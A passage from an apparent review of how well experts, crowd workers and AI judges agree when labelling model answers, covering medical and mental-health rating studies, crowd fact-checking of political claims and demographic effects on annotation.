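- Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts, a crowd and three AI models rate 200 supportive conversations on points such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice. The typical kappa between two experts was 0.58, and between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 0.60. The model also tended to agree with experts on the same points on which they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.67). For crowd workers this correlation was only 0.17.
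- *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI models and crowd workers with the people who had originally labelled texts for 14 research papers. The AI models were closer to the original labels in 11 of the 14, with an average agreement of 0.33 compared with 0.20 for the crowd.
- In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd workers' agreement with experts on whether summaries were consistent was −0.35, worse than chance, while an AI judge reached 0.65. The crowd workers gave much the same ratings whichever of four qualities they were supposed to assess.

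These results are compatible with Jha's. MultiPref's labels record which answer a rater preferred overall, so each rater decides what counts. Written criteria remove much of that freedom, and Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers tend not to read complex guidelines. An AI model can apply an expert's checklist well and still have overall preferences closer to a crowd's.

A checklist does not supply missing knowledge, though. When Szymanski and colleagues also asked which answer was more accurate, the ordinary judge agreed with dietitians only 56% of the time and with psychologists 80% of the time. Both figures rest on even fewer prompts than the overall ones, but they suggest that a developer should test an AI judge against specialists in each subject before using it to replace them.

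### Recruiting researchers as raters

A developer can also recruit only raters who know the subject, rather than adding a few experts to a crowd. *SciArena* did this for questions about scientific literature. In its first phase, it recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. The site later opened to the wider research community, and by January 2026 it had collected 20,832 votes.

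To check the first group's votes, the project took 100 questions from each of four disciplines and asked a second researcher with a closely matched background to judge the same answers. The original raters also judged a set of their own comparisons again after at least two weeks:

| Discipline | Agreement with a second researcher (kappa) | Agreement with own earlier vote (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 87% (0.82) | 91% (0.89) |
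| Natural science | 82% (0.76) | 94% (0.91) |
| Engineering | 82% (0.75) | 93% (0.91) |
| Humanities and social sciences | 78% (0.70) | 96% (0.94) |

Researchers in the humanities and social sciences were the most consistent with themselves and the least consistent with each other. Carelessness would have lowered both figures, so their disagreement more likely comes from stable differences in what they know or value.

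*SciArena*'s raters agreed far more often than MultiPref's experts, who disagreed about half the time. Stricter recruitment may explain the gap, but so may other differences between the projects. *SciArena* trained its raters, matched the second rater to the question and removed most formatting from the answers. Both answers to a question also drew on the same set of retrieved papers. No crowd workers judged the same answers, so nobody knows how often a crowd would have agreed under these conditions.

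Matching experts closely to the topic may matter more than their general qualifications. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) showed experts 151 points on which they and an AI judge had disagreed about 20 long AI-written reports, along with the judge's reasoning where available. Experts whose speciality was only near the topic deferred to the judge more often than experts on the exact topic. They may have been right to, since the reasoning sometimes explained details they didn't know. But their final labels are then partly the AI judge's, which defeats the purpose if a developer hired them as an independent check.

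*SciArena* reports the same limit. Three of its creators, also researchers, reviewed 150 votes by other researchers in the wider community and could not assess 17 of them (about one in nine) because the subject was unfamiliar. Of the other 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 (9%) wrong, though these verdicts are opinions too.

AI judges did poorly at predicting the researchers' choices. The best model *SciArena* tested, OpenAI's o3, matched 65.1% of 2,000 votes without ties, where guessing would match 50%. o3 was released in 2025, and newer models may do better. Szymanski and colleagues found similar agreement, 64% to 68%, between AI judges and dietitians and psychologists. In both cases, a second specialist agreed with the first more often than the judge did.

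### What a difference between pools leaves open

These comparisons don't measure label accuracy because they have no reference answers. When experts and crowd workers choose opposite winners, one pool may have missed a false claim. Both may instead have noticed the same things but weighed them differently, for example if the experts wanted a fuller answer and the crowd a shorter one. The reversal may also be chance, as in the calculation with four identical raters. MultiPref's 265 reversals probably include all three kinds, so treating them all as crowd errors would be wrong.

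Style may influence experts too, even when the dispute is about a fact in their subject. Xu and colleagues found that picking the longer answer matched their experts' choice 68% of the time. The same rule matched the choices of WebGPT's crowd workers only 52% to 57% of the time. The experts may have preferred longer answers because these are often more complete, or because length impressed them, and we can't tell which from their votes alone.

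Written explanations can help here, because some contain claims that a developer can check to find out which rater was right. The objection about blood thinners is one example. In another, from Sachdeva and colleagues, an answer described uranium as a fairly rare element, and the expert cited the World Nuclear Association to show that it is not. An explanation such as "too much detail" contains no claim to check, which suggests that the raters differ in taste.

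A developer could therefore collect explanations only where the two pools prefer opposite answers, and check the factual ones against sources. One person would need roughly 65 to 130 hours to review all 265 of these comparisons, at the 15 to 30 minutes each that Xu and colleagues' experts took. That is feasible, and it would measure how accurate the labels are for part of the disagreement. It would not cover the roughly 2,200 comparisons on which all four raters gave the same label, and the raters may have preferred a false answer in some of those as well.

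## Medical and mental health answers

The comparisons of experts and crowd workers on general prompts had no reference answers, so they couldn't show which group was right. In medicine, researchers have used physicians' judgements of accuracy as a reference and compared them with lay people's ratings of the same answers. This approach depends on physicians agreeing with each other, and they agree much more on some questions than on others.

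### Lay trust in inaccurate advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, answering "Yes" (3 points), "Maybe" (2) or "No" (1). The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 out of 12 points counted as high accuracy, and the other 44% as low accuracy. *NEJM AI* published the paper in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

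In the main experiment, 96 lay people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers came from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. All rows except the first use a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
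| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would then seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. Their willingness to follow the advice and their intention to seek medical attention did not differ significantly between the three groups.

The validity figures suggest what preference labels might look like, although nobody in this experiment compared two answers. Suppose a rater sees a high-accuracy and a low-accuracy AI answer to the same question, judges each independently at the rates in the table, and picks at random when both seem valid or both invalid. The rater will find only the high-accuracy answer valid with probability 0.95 × 0.13 = 0.12, and only the low-accuracy one with probability 0.87 × 0.05 = 0.04. In the other 83% of pairs the rater guesses, so overall the rater picks the more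 accurate answer only about 54% of the time. Real raters might do better, since seeing the answers side by side can expose a contradiction.

An answer could be classed as "low accuracy" without any physician calling it inaccurate, because three "Maybe" verdicts and one "Yes" add up to 9 points, which falls in that group. Some of the low scores may also reflect distrust of AI, since the four physicians knew they were judging AI answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while other physicians who did not know the source rated the two about equally.

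The doctors' answers are also a weak standard for comparison. Many read like hurried forum posts, and participants found them harder to understand than either kind of AI answer. Comparing the two kinds of AI answer is more informative. Participants rated the accurate ones only slightly higher on validity and trust.

Shekar and colleagues also tested whether a stated source changes these ratings. They told another 100 people that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, whatever the real source. The "doctor" label raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers compared with either other label, but had no detectable effect on trust in low-accuracy ones. Source labels had little effect on ratings overall. Without a label, people guessed the source correctly only about half the time. Developers can avoid this bias by hiding the source from raters, and the physicians' results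 suggest that doing so matters at least as much for experts.

### When lay people notice bad advice

Lay people sometimes do much better. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about five health problems. On average, 75% of participants agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and only 23% said the same of an inaccurate one. Inaccuracy lowered trust by about 2 points on a seven-point scale. Each health problem had one inaccurate answer:

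| Health problem | Thought the inaccurate answer was accurate | Thought it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | 36% | 42% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 42% |
| Rash | 22% | 58% |
| Child with high fever | 17% | 71% |
| Heartburn | 11% | 77% |

Whether people spot false reassurance may depend more on how crude the error is than on how dangerous they know the condition to be. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that it is easier to spot for widely known dangers, such as chest pain, than for heartburn, but their own figures for those two problems show the opposite. The heartburn answer told the user to ignore the symptom because heartburn is never dangerous. The headache answer blamed eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water, which sounds like ordinary good advice.

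The two studies' results may also differ because Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write inaccurate answers on purpose, while Shekar and colleagues used answers that GPT-3 gave when simply asked the question. Most errors in preference data are also unintentional, so the less encouraging result from Shekar and colleagues is probably the better guide. Denecke and Gabarron also judged the accuracy of the answers themselves, without a clinician.

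The study also varied tone and disclaimers, but not in a way that isolates the effect of either. Participants rated the answers written to sound tentative as slightly more confident on average (5.0 out of 7) than the answers written to sound confident (4.9). Confidence ratings followed accuracy instead, averaging 5.4 for accurate answers and 4.0 for inaccurate ones. People may be reluctant to call an answer confident when they think it is wrong, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence from other subjects that assertive wording hides errors.

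Between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after an answer with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to 88% after an answer without one. The answers differed in too many other ways to tell whether the disclaimers helped.

### Physicians and lay people scoring the same chatbots

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same 90 answers, which three chatbots had written in reply to 30 posts on a medical question forum. The two groups rated different qualities, all from 1 to 5:

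| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

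Physicians' accuracy scores differed by 0.54 points between the best and worst chatbot, while lay trust scores differed by only 0.15. Lay scores for actionability, meaning whether the answer gives clear steps to take, differed by 0.71 points, so Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that lay people rated the chatbots much alike holds for trust but not for actionability. The chatbots ranked in the same order on actionability as on physician-rated accuracy, and in the reverse order on ease of understanding. If raters were choosing between these answers, the label could depend heavily on whether they cared more about clear steps or easy reading.

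Afolabi and colleagues also checked whether the two groups agreed about individual answers by correlating lay trust with physician-rated accuracy across the 30 questions for each chatbot. The correlations were 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT, where 1 would mean that trust rose in exact proportion to accuracy and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

With only 30 questions, each of these numbers is very uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r from n questions is

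tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

This gives 0.14 to 0.71 for Gemini and −0.33 to 0.39 for ChatGPT. The data are not enough to show that lay trust followed accuracy more closely for one than for the other.

The study also reports 45 correlations, comparing three lay ratings with five physician ratings for each of three chatbots. If none of them were real, about two would pass the usual 5% test by chance. Eight passed, so there is probably some relationship, but none of the eight would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Two of the strongest were between lay trust and physicians' ratings of logical consistency, at 0.50 for ChatGPT and 0.45 for Gemini. This pattern is plausible because a reader can notice that an answer contradicts itself without knowing medicine, but the correlation for Claude was only 0.11.

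The raters were also an unusual group. The lay people were about 25 on average, and half were still studying for a first degree. Most of the physicians were still in training. The study is useful mainly as a design that others could repeat with several hundred questions.

### How often physicians agree

Two of these studies used physicians' judgments as the reference, so the extent to which physicians agree with each other limits what the results can show. The largest source of data is HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025. For part of it, physicians read chatbot answers and decided whether each one met a written criterion. HealthBench reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, and an AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

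*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, and nearly every case had two physicians. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The implied agreement of 77.5% is above the published range, probably because that range comes from a measure that gives the rarer verdict equal weight. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two would agree by chance in 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of cases, which makes kappa only about 0.36.

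Few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Differences in strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as inconsistency in judgement, but their statistical model has no term for the individual case, so that share also includes real differences between good and bad answers. Based on the disagreement rate, disagreement between physicians accounts for a little over 60% of the variation in verdicts.

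Medical specialty did little to predict where physicians disagreed. The disagreement rate was 21% in family medicine, 24% in emergency medicine and 25% in ophthalmology, and no two specialties differed clearly. Simple features of the text, such as length, also barely helped predict which cases physicians would disagree on.

Missing information was a better guide. A separate group process among physicians had already sorted some of the questions by type of uncertainty:

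| Type of uncertainty in the question | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Physicians may agree that a good answer should admit when medical knowledge is uncertain. But when a patient leaves out their age or current medication, each physician may picture a different patient and judge the answer for that patient. A developer could look for such prompts and add the missing details before collecting labels. It is unclear how much this would help, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody has added the details and measured agreement again.

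### Psychiatrists rating replies to people in distress

The same problem is harder with replies to people in distress. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 8 and 13 years of clinical experience, rate 360 replies by four AI models. The researchers wrote the users' messages, which covered problems from attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to suicidal thoughts. After practising with the scale together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist separately rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. These included correctness, empathy, severity of potential harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply conveys the limits of an AI and advises professional help.

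Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is designed for numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = V(replies) / (V(replies) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(replies) is the variance between replies, V(raters) is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and V(rest) is the remaining variance, such as from one rater's particular reaction to one reply. An ICC of 1 means the raters agreed exactly on every reply's score. An ICC near 0 means you can learn almost nothing about a reply from its score. Researchers conventionally call an ICC below 0.40 poor.

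All eight factors fell below that line. The highest was 0.295, for active listening, and the lowest was 0.087, for boundaries. Averaging several experts raises the figure to

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

for k experts. Three psychiatrists together reach only 0.22 on boundaries, and it would take about 32 to reach 0.75, the conventional threshold for "excellent".

These figures don't show that psychiatrists are unusually divided. The five physicians in Afolabi and colleagues' study had an ICC of 0.49 for their averaged scores, which the same formula converts to about 0.16 for a single physician, within the psychiatrists' range. An ICC also falls when the replies are similar in quality, because V(replies) is then small, so it can be low even if the raters' scores are always close.

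An ICC of this kind can also exaggerate the problem for preference labels. If one psychiatrist gives two replies 5 and 4, and a stricter one gives them 3 and 2, the scores are far apart but both psychiatrists prefer the first reply. Strictness differed widely here, with the most lenient psychiatrist (A) scoring higher than the strictest (C) in 52% of ratings and lower in only 15%. But they differed in more than strictness, since C gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries. If C compared two replies picked at random, both would have a 2 about 85% of the time. Boundaries would then give C no reason to prefer either reply, while A might have a clear favourite. Jafari and colleagues did not collect preferences, so it is unknown how often the psychiatrists would have chosen different replies.

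### Suicide, self-harm and clinical frameworks

Disagreement was greater on the more dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues measured it as the average distance between each rating and the mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The average was 0.60 for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. They describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although disagreement was slightly higher for replies about hallucinations. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was 0.14 points, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.26, so it is probably real but not large.

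The team then interviewed each psychiatrist to find out why they disagreed. A looked first at whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Because an AI cannot know these, C gave high marks for boundaries only when the reply included a reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

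Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts follow different clinical frameworks, each of them defensible, and that averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds. In the boundaries ratings, for example, when expert A gave a reply a 4, expert C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. The average is 3, which the rating guide defines as a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still slightly too directive, a description neither expert had chosen.

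Carelessness is unlikely to explain a pattern this regular, but the rating guide may have caused part of it. A score of 2 meant that the reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role. A reply that avoids overstepping but doesn't state the AI's role fits neither description. Raters would probably have agreed much more if they had answered two separate questions, one on whether the reply identifies itself as an AI's and one on whether it recommends professional help. In Kumar and colleagues' work, experts rated supportive conversations on specific points and agreed fairly well. Specific questions still would not settle whether an AI should identify itself in every reply, and A and C do disagree about that.

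The harm ratings are harder to reconcile with the explanation that C had a consistently stricter outlook. Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the replies as the most harmful, because C gave the highest harm scores, averaging over 4.7. In the rating guide, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the replies as safer than the other two experts did.

The study also has only one person for each framework, so differences in the ratings could come from the framework or from that person's habits. The psychiatrists explained their ratings after giving them, and people can find principled reasons for choices they made on instinct. None of them rated the same reply twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from each expert's own inconsistency.

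### What an expert can settle

A pharmacist can look up whether a dose of a common medicine is safe for a child of a given weight. A lay rater may prefer an answer with the wrong dose because it reads well. Hiring a pharmacist to label the answers corrects this error, and a second pharmacist can check the labels against the same source. Developers should still ask experts for their source as well as their verdict, since the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study seem to have judged accuracy partly by who had written the answer.

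Psychiatrists, like lay raters, may disagree about how firmly to urge someone with suicidal thoughts to call a crisis line, and they can't look up the right answer in a reference book. Replacing the lay raters with three psychiatrists may therefore leave the developer with another disagreement, and a different three might produce a different dataset. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start and keeping each expert's ratings separate. The developer then has to choose an approach openly instead of averaging the ratings.

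Low agreement alone does not show which kind of question a developer faces, because experts can also disagree about a factual question when it is very hard. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time, but only 48% for atypia, a borderline abnormality. Better tests or more readers may help in such cases.

Medicine and mental health don't divide neatly into questions of fact and questions of judgement either. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, clinical psychologists agreed with each other almost as often as dietitians did. A single reply can also involve both kinds of question. If someone writes that they have taken too many painkillers but feel fine, whether they are in danger is a medical fact, and how to tell them is a matter of judgement. Coyne recommends labelling the two separately.

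Some questions that seem to be matters of clinical philosophy may also have factual answers that nobody knows yet. One of the psychiatrists said of rating replies on the page, "There's no blood test for a good response." Evidence on which replies lead people to seek help and which put them off could persuade both A and B, but collecting it would require following users for months.

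## Crowd fact-checking and the rater's background

Physicians and psychiatrists often disagreed with each other, so their ratings were an uncertain standard for judging anyone else's. Political claims have a firmer standard because professional fact-checkers have published verdicts on thousands of them. Researchers can ask crowd workers to rate the same claims and test whether political party, age or education predicts how closely their ratings match the verdicts. These workers rate single statements instead of choosing between two answers, but a rater who compares answers about politics needs similar knowledge and may have similar loyalties.

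### Party, political views and cognitive reflection

In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020), about 600 US crowd workers judged how true 180 statements by politicians were. The US site PolitiFact had already rated the 120 statements by Democrats and Republicans on six levels, from "pants-on-fire" to "true". RMIT ABC Fact Check, an Australian fact-checking unit, had rated the 60 statements by Liberal and Labor politicians on three levels. The workers used a scale with 3, 6 or 101 levels, and ten workers rated each statement on each scale. They also had to give a web page as evidence, using a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' own sites.

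Individual workers barely agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.07 and 0.13, whichever scale they used. But when Roitero and colleagues averaged ten ratings per statement and merged PolitiFact's six levels into two, the averages clearly separated the truer statements from the falser ones, though the crowd did worse on statements in the middle of the scale. Averaging can have this effect even when agreement is very low. If alpha is treated like an intraclass correlation, the formula for the reliability of an average gives 0.41 to 0.60 for ten workers.

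To compare workers with different backgrounds, the study calculated each worker's "discernment":

discernment = z(true statements) − z(false statements)

Here z is how far a worker's ratings are above or below other workers' ratings, in standard deviations. A worker gets a high score by rating true statements higher than others do and false statements lower.

Discernment differed by workers' political views, averaging 0.25 for liberals and −0.21 for conservatives, but not significantly by the party they said they identified with (p = 0.32). Workers who opposed a wall on the southern US border also scored higher than those who supported it (0.17 against −0.38), but views on environmental regulation made no significant difference. Roitero and colleagues treat the wall question as a measure of implicit political orientation because opinion on it divides sharply by party.

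These results don't justify choosing raters by their politics. The 95% interval for the gap between liberals and conservatives runs from 0.03 to 0.88, so the true gap could be tiny. The groups also overlap heavily. Given the reported spread of scores, a randomly chosen liberal would outscore a randomly chosen conservative only about 59% of the time.

Workers also took a short cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people stop to question a tempting wrong answer. One question asked how long nine farmers need to plant nine trees if three farmers plant three trees in three hours. The tempting answer is nine hours, but the correct answer is three. Test scores correlated with discernment at 0.15, accounting for about 2% of the variation between workers. Older workers were also slightly more discerning, but education and income had no significant relationship with discernment.

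Discernment can fail to reveal partisan bias when half the statements come from each party. Suppose a worker rates every statement by their own party one point too high and every statement by the other party one point too low. These errors cancel out among the true statements and among the false ones, so the worker's discernment doesn't change. Workers from the two parties could therefore have the same average discernment even if each group strongly favoured its own politicians.

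### Seven predictions about errors

Draws, La Barbera and colleagues tested for this favouritism directly in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022). They first looked for patterns in an existing dataset of 180 statements rated by 200 workers. They then preregistered seven predictions and ran a new study on the same statements, which a different group of 302 US workers completed. They converted all ratings and verdicts to −1, 0 or 1 and subtracted the verdict from the rating, so a positive error means the worker overrated the statement's truthfulness.

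| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers overrate truthfulness in general | Supported (average error 0.33) |
| Workers overrate statements by people they like | Supported (correlation 0.25) |
| More confident workers are more biased | Supported (correlation 0.20) |
| Workers with a stronger belief in science are less biased | Opposite result |
| Workers who trust politics more are more biased | Not supported |
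| Workers with better cognitive reflection are less biased | Not supported |
| Workers favour statements that match their own politics | Not supported (p = 0.11) |

The surprising result for belief in science is weak because it appeared only when the analysis held the other traits constant. On its own, belief in science had no notable correlation with bias.

It is also unclear what "biased" means in four of these rows, the ones on confidence, science, trust and cognitive reflection. Draws and colleagues describe their measure as the average absolute error, which counts overrating and underrating equally. But their figures suggest it may be the size of each worker's average error, in which overrating one statement cancels underrating another. In the earlier dataset, workers' average errors had a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.42. If these averages follow a bell curve, dropping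 their minus signs gives a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.31, close to the 0.42 and 0.31 reported for the absolute measure. Under this second measure, someone who called every true statement false and every false statement true would appear unbiased. The four results would then concern a general lean towards belief or disbelief, and wouldn't contradict the small link between cognitive reflection and discernment.

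The sample may also have hidden a real effect of party. Only 11% of the people who started the task finished it. Among those who did, 53% supported the border wall but only 27% called themselves Republicans, so at least a quarter supported the wall without calling themselves Republicans. That fits poorly with polling that Roitero and colleagues cite, in which 93% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic opposed the wall. Some workers may have answered the background questions carelessly.

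The study's clearest practical advice is to hide who made a statement, since workers' feelings about the speaker affected their ratings. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a thesis whose 2025 edition reprints the study, lists 39 biases that might affect fact-checking. Researchers chose them from 221 known biases by asking whether they could describe a situation in which each would matter, so most of the 39 are hypotheses.

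### Checking claims with a partisan chatbot

Raters can now ask a chatbot to check a claim, but the chatbot may have a political slant. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments on this with 705 US adults. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot that could search the web, and rated it again. The researchers built left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the chatbot by restricting its news sources and telling the model which ideology to reflect. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

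| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Wrong verdicts lowered trust in true headlines about as much as correct verdicts raised it. Political distance between the user and the chatbot mattered little. In the first experiment, a correct verdict on a true headline raised trust less when both the headline and the chatbot were far from the user's politics, but false headlines showed no such pattern. Every participant who rated the headlines twice used a chatbot in between, so some of the change in trust could come from thinking again or from guessing what the researchers wanted.

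The chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, helped by an instruction to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. Letting raters check answers this way would probably make their labels more accurate overall. But if all the raters used the same chatbot, its mistakes would push liberals and conservatives in the same direction and could introduce new errors shared by both groups.

### Raters' backgrounds without a verdict

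Most research on raters' backgrounds concerns judgements that nobody can check against a published verdict, such as whether a comment is offensive. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 US raters judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 judgements per conversation, compared with the usual three to five.

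They then measured agreement within racial and ethnic groups, and which group was most consistent depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed with each other most on a standard reliability statistic, while White raters agreed most when the measure was the share of raters choosing the most popular answer. An in-house safety expert also labelled every conversation, but that label is another opinion about what counts as unsafe, so it can't establish which group was right.

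Another dataset, POPQUORN (2023), covers several tasks with raters recruited to resemble the US population. In two of them, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments, and 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 emails. Both of POPQUORN's creators also worked on *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which cites the dataset as evidence that raters' backgrounds affect their labels across different tasks. The paper's own experiments suggest that demographics are still a poor guide to how an individual will rate something.

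Orlikowski and colleagues trained a language model to predict individual raters' labels in five datasets, including DICES and the two POPQUORN tasks. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number that let the model learn from that rater's past labels. On new texts labeled by raters already in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification number did not improve them further.

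The small benefit of demographics was also misleading. It came mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, which the model could use to identify them. Demographics gave no consistent gain for raters with common combinations, and they hardly helped the model predict the labels of raters who were not in its training data.

Groups can differ even when knowing a rater's group doesn't help predict that rater's labels. Suppose 60% of one group and 52% of another consider a comment offensive. The best guess for a rater in either group is "offensive", so knowing the group doesn't make the guess more accurate. A developer who wants to predict one rater's labels should use that rater's past labels, but the average label across the rater pool can still shift when the mix of groups changes.

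Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, measured how much of the variation in labels comes from the item itself. Six people had judged whether each of 6,920 tweets in English or Spanish was sexist. The study's statistical model estimated a variance of 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between raters and 0.30 between languages. In this type of model, the leftover variance has a standard value of 3.29, so the share for tweets is

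33.72 / (33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29) = 79%

By the same calculation, differences between raters account for 13% of the variance, and 8% is left unexplained. The abstract attributes 8% to demographics, but that figure appears to be the unexplained share. The model treats demographics separately, so none of these shares measures their effect. The conclusion that the tweet matters most still holds.

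Some background effects were large but hard to interpret. A Black rater had 5.5 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist compared with an otherwise similar white rater. Living in Africa rather than Europe multiplied the odds by 0.06. Combined, these effects give a Black rater in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of a white rater in Europe. Comparing raters by race alone would mix these opposite effects.

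A high share of variance attributed to the item is not evidence that the labels are right. If nearly all raters misjudge an item in the same way, the analysis attributes their error to the item, because the raters don't differ.

Developers who lack raters from some group might simulate them by telling an AI model to judge as a member of that group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tried this with 23 models and found that it moved the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups. Without such instructions, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated raters. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found no group that models favoured consistently across four datasets. The two results are partly consistent.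 In Brown and colleagues' tests, models agreed more with white raters on the POPQUORN tasks, which make up two of the three tasks in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, but less with white raters on a separate toxicity dataset. Disagreement among the human raters about a text predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their demographics did.

### Different labels and less accurate labels

Two groups can label differently and still be equally accurate. Suppose raters compare true and false answers about politics, and the true answer favours party X in half the pairs and party Y in the other half. The table shows how often each group picks the true answer:

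| | Truth favours X | Truth favours Y | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of X | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Supporters of Y | 55% | 95% | 75% |

The groups' accuracy differs by 40 percentage points on every pair, yet neither group is more accurate overall. The mix of raters still affects how often a majority is right. If raters judge independently, a majority of eleven drawn at random from an even mix of supporters is right about 97% of the time. A majority of eleven supporters of X is right only about 82% of the time, because it does much worse when the truth favours Y.

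Balancing a pool helps only when the groups make opposite errors. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) describes a study in which about 90 Americans a day judged popular articles from low-quality news sources within 72 hours of publication. The study compared their judgements with the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers. With simple methods of combining judgements, randomly chosen crowds and ideologically balanced crowds both matched that verdict less than 63% of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%, and a single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time.

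If opposite partisan errors had been the main problem, balancing the crowd should have helped, unless the random crowds were already well mixed. Lack of information about new stories seems at least as likely an explanation, and it would affect raters on both sides. Sanderson and Tucker contrast their results with a more encouraging study from the same year, in which small, politically balanced crowds did about as well as fact-checkers. Many of the articles in that study were months or years old, so the facts were better established.

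When groups have different biases, the more biased group is also not necessarily less accurate on a particular question. In the earlier dataset that Draws and colleagues analysed, workers tended to rate statements as truer than they were, especially when a statement suited their own side. The average worker was more accurate about other parties' statements than about their own party's, because scepticism towards opponents offset the general tendency to overrate.

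### Demographic splits as a warning

A developer without reference answers could compare labels from different groups of raters and flag any domain where the groups disagree. Researchers can test this idea on crowd fact-checking, where verdicts can serve as reference answers.

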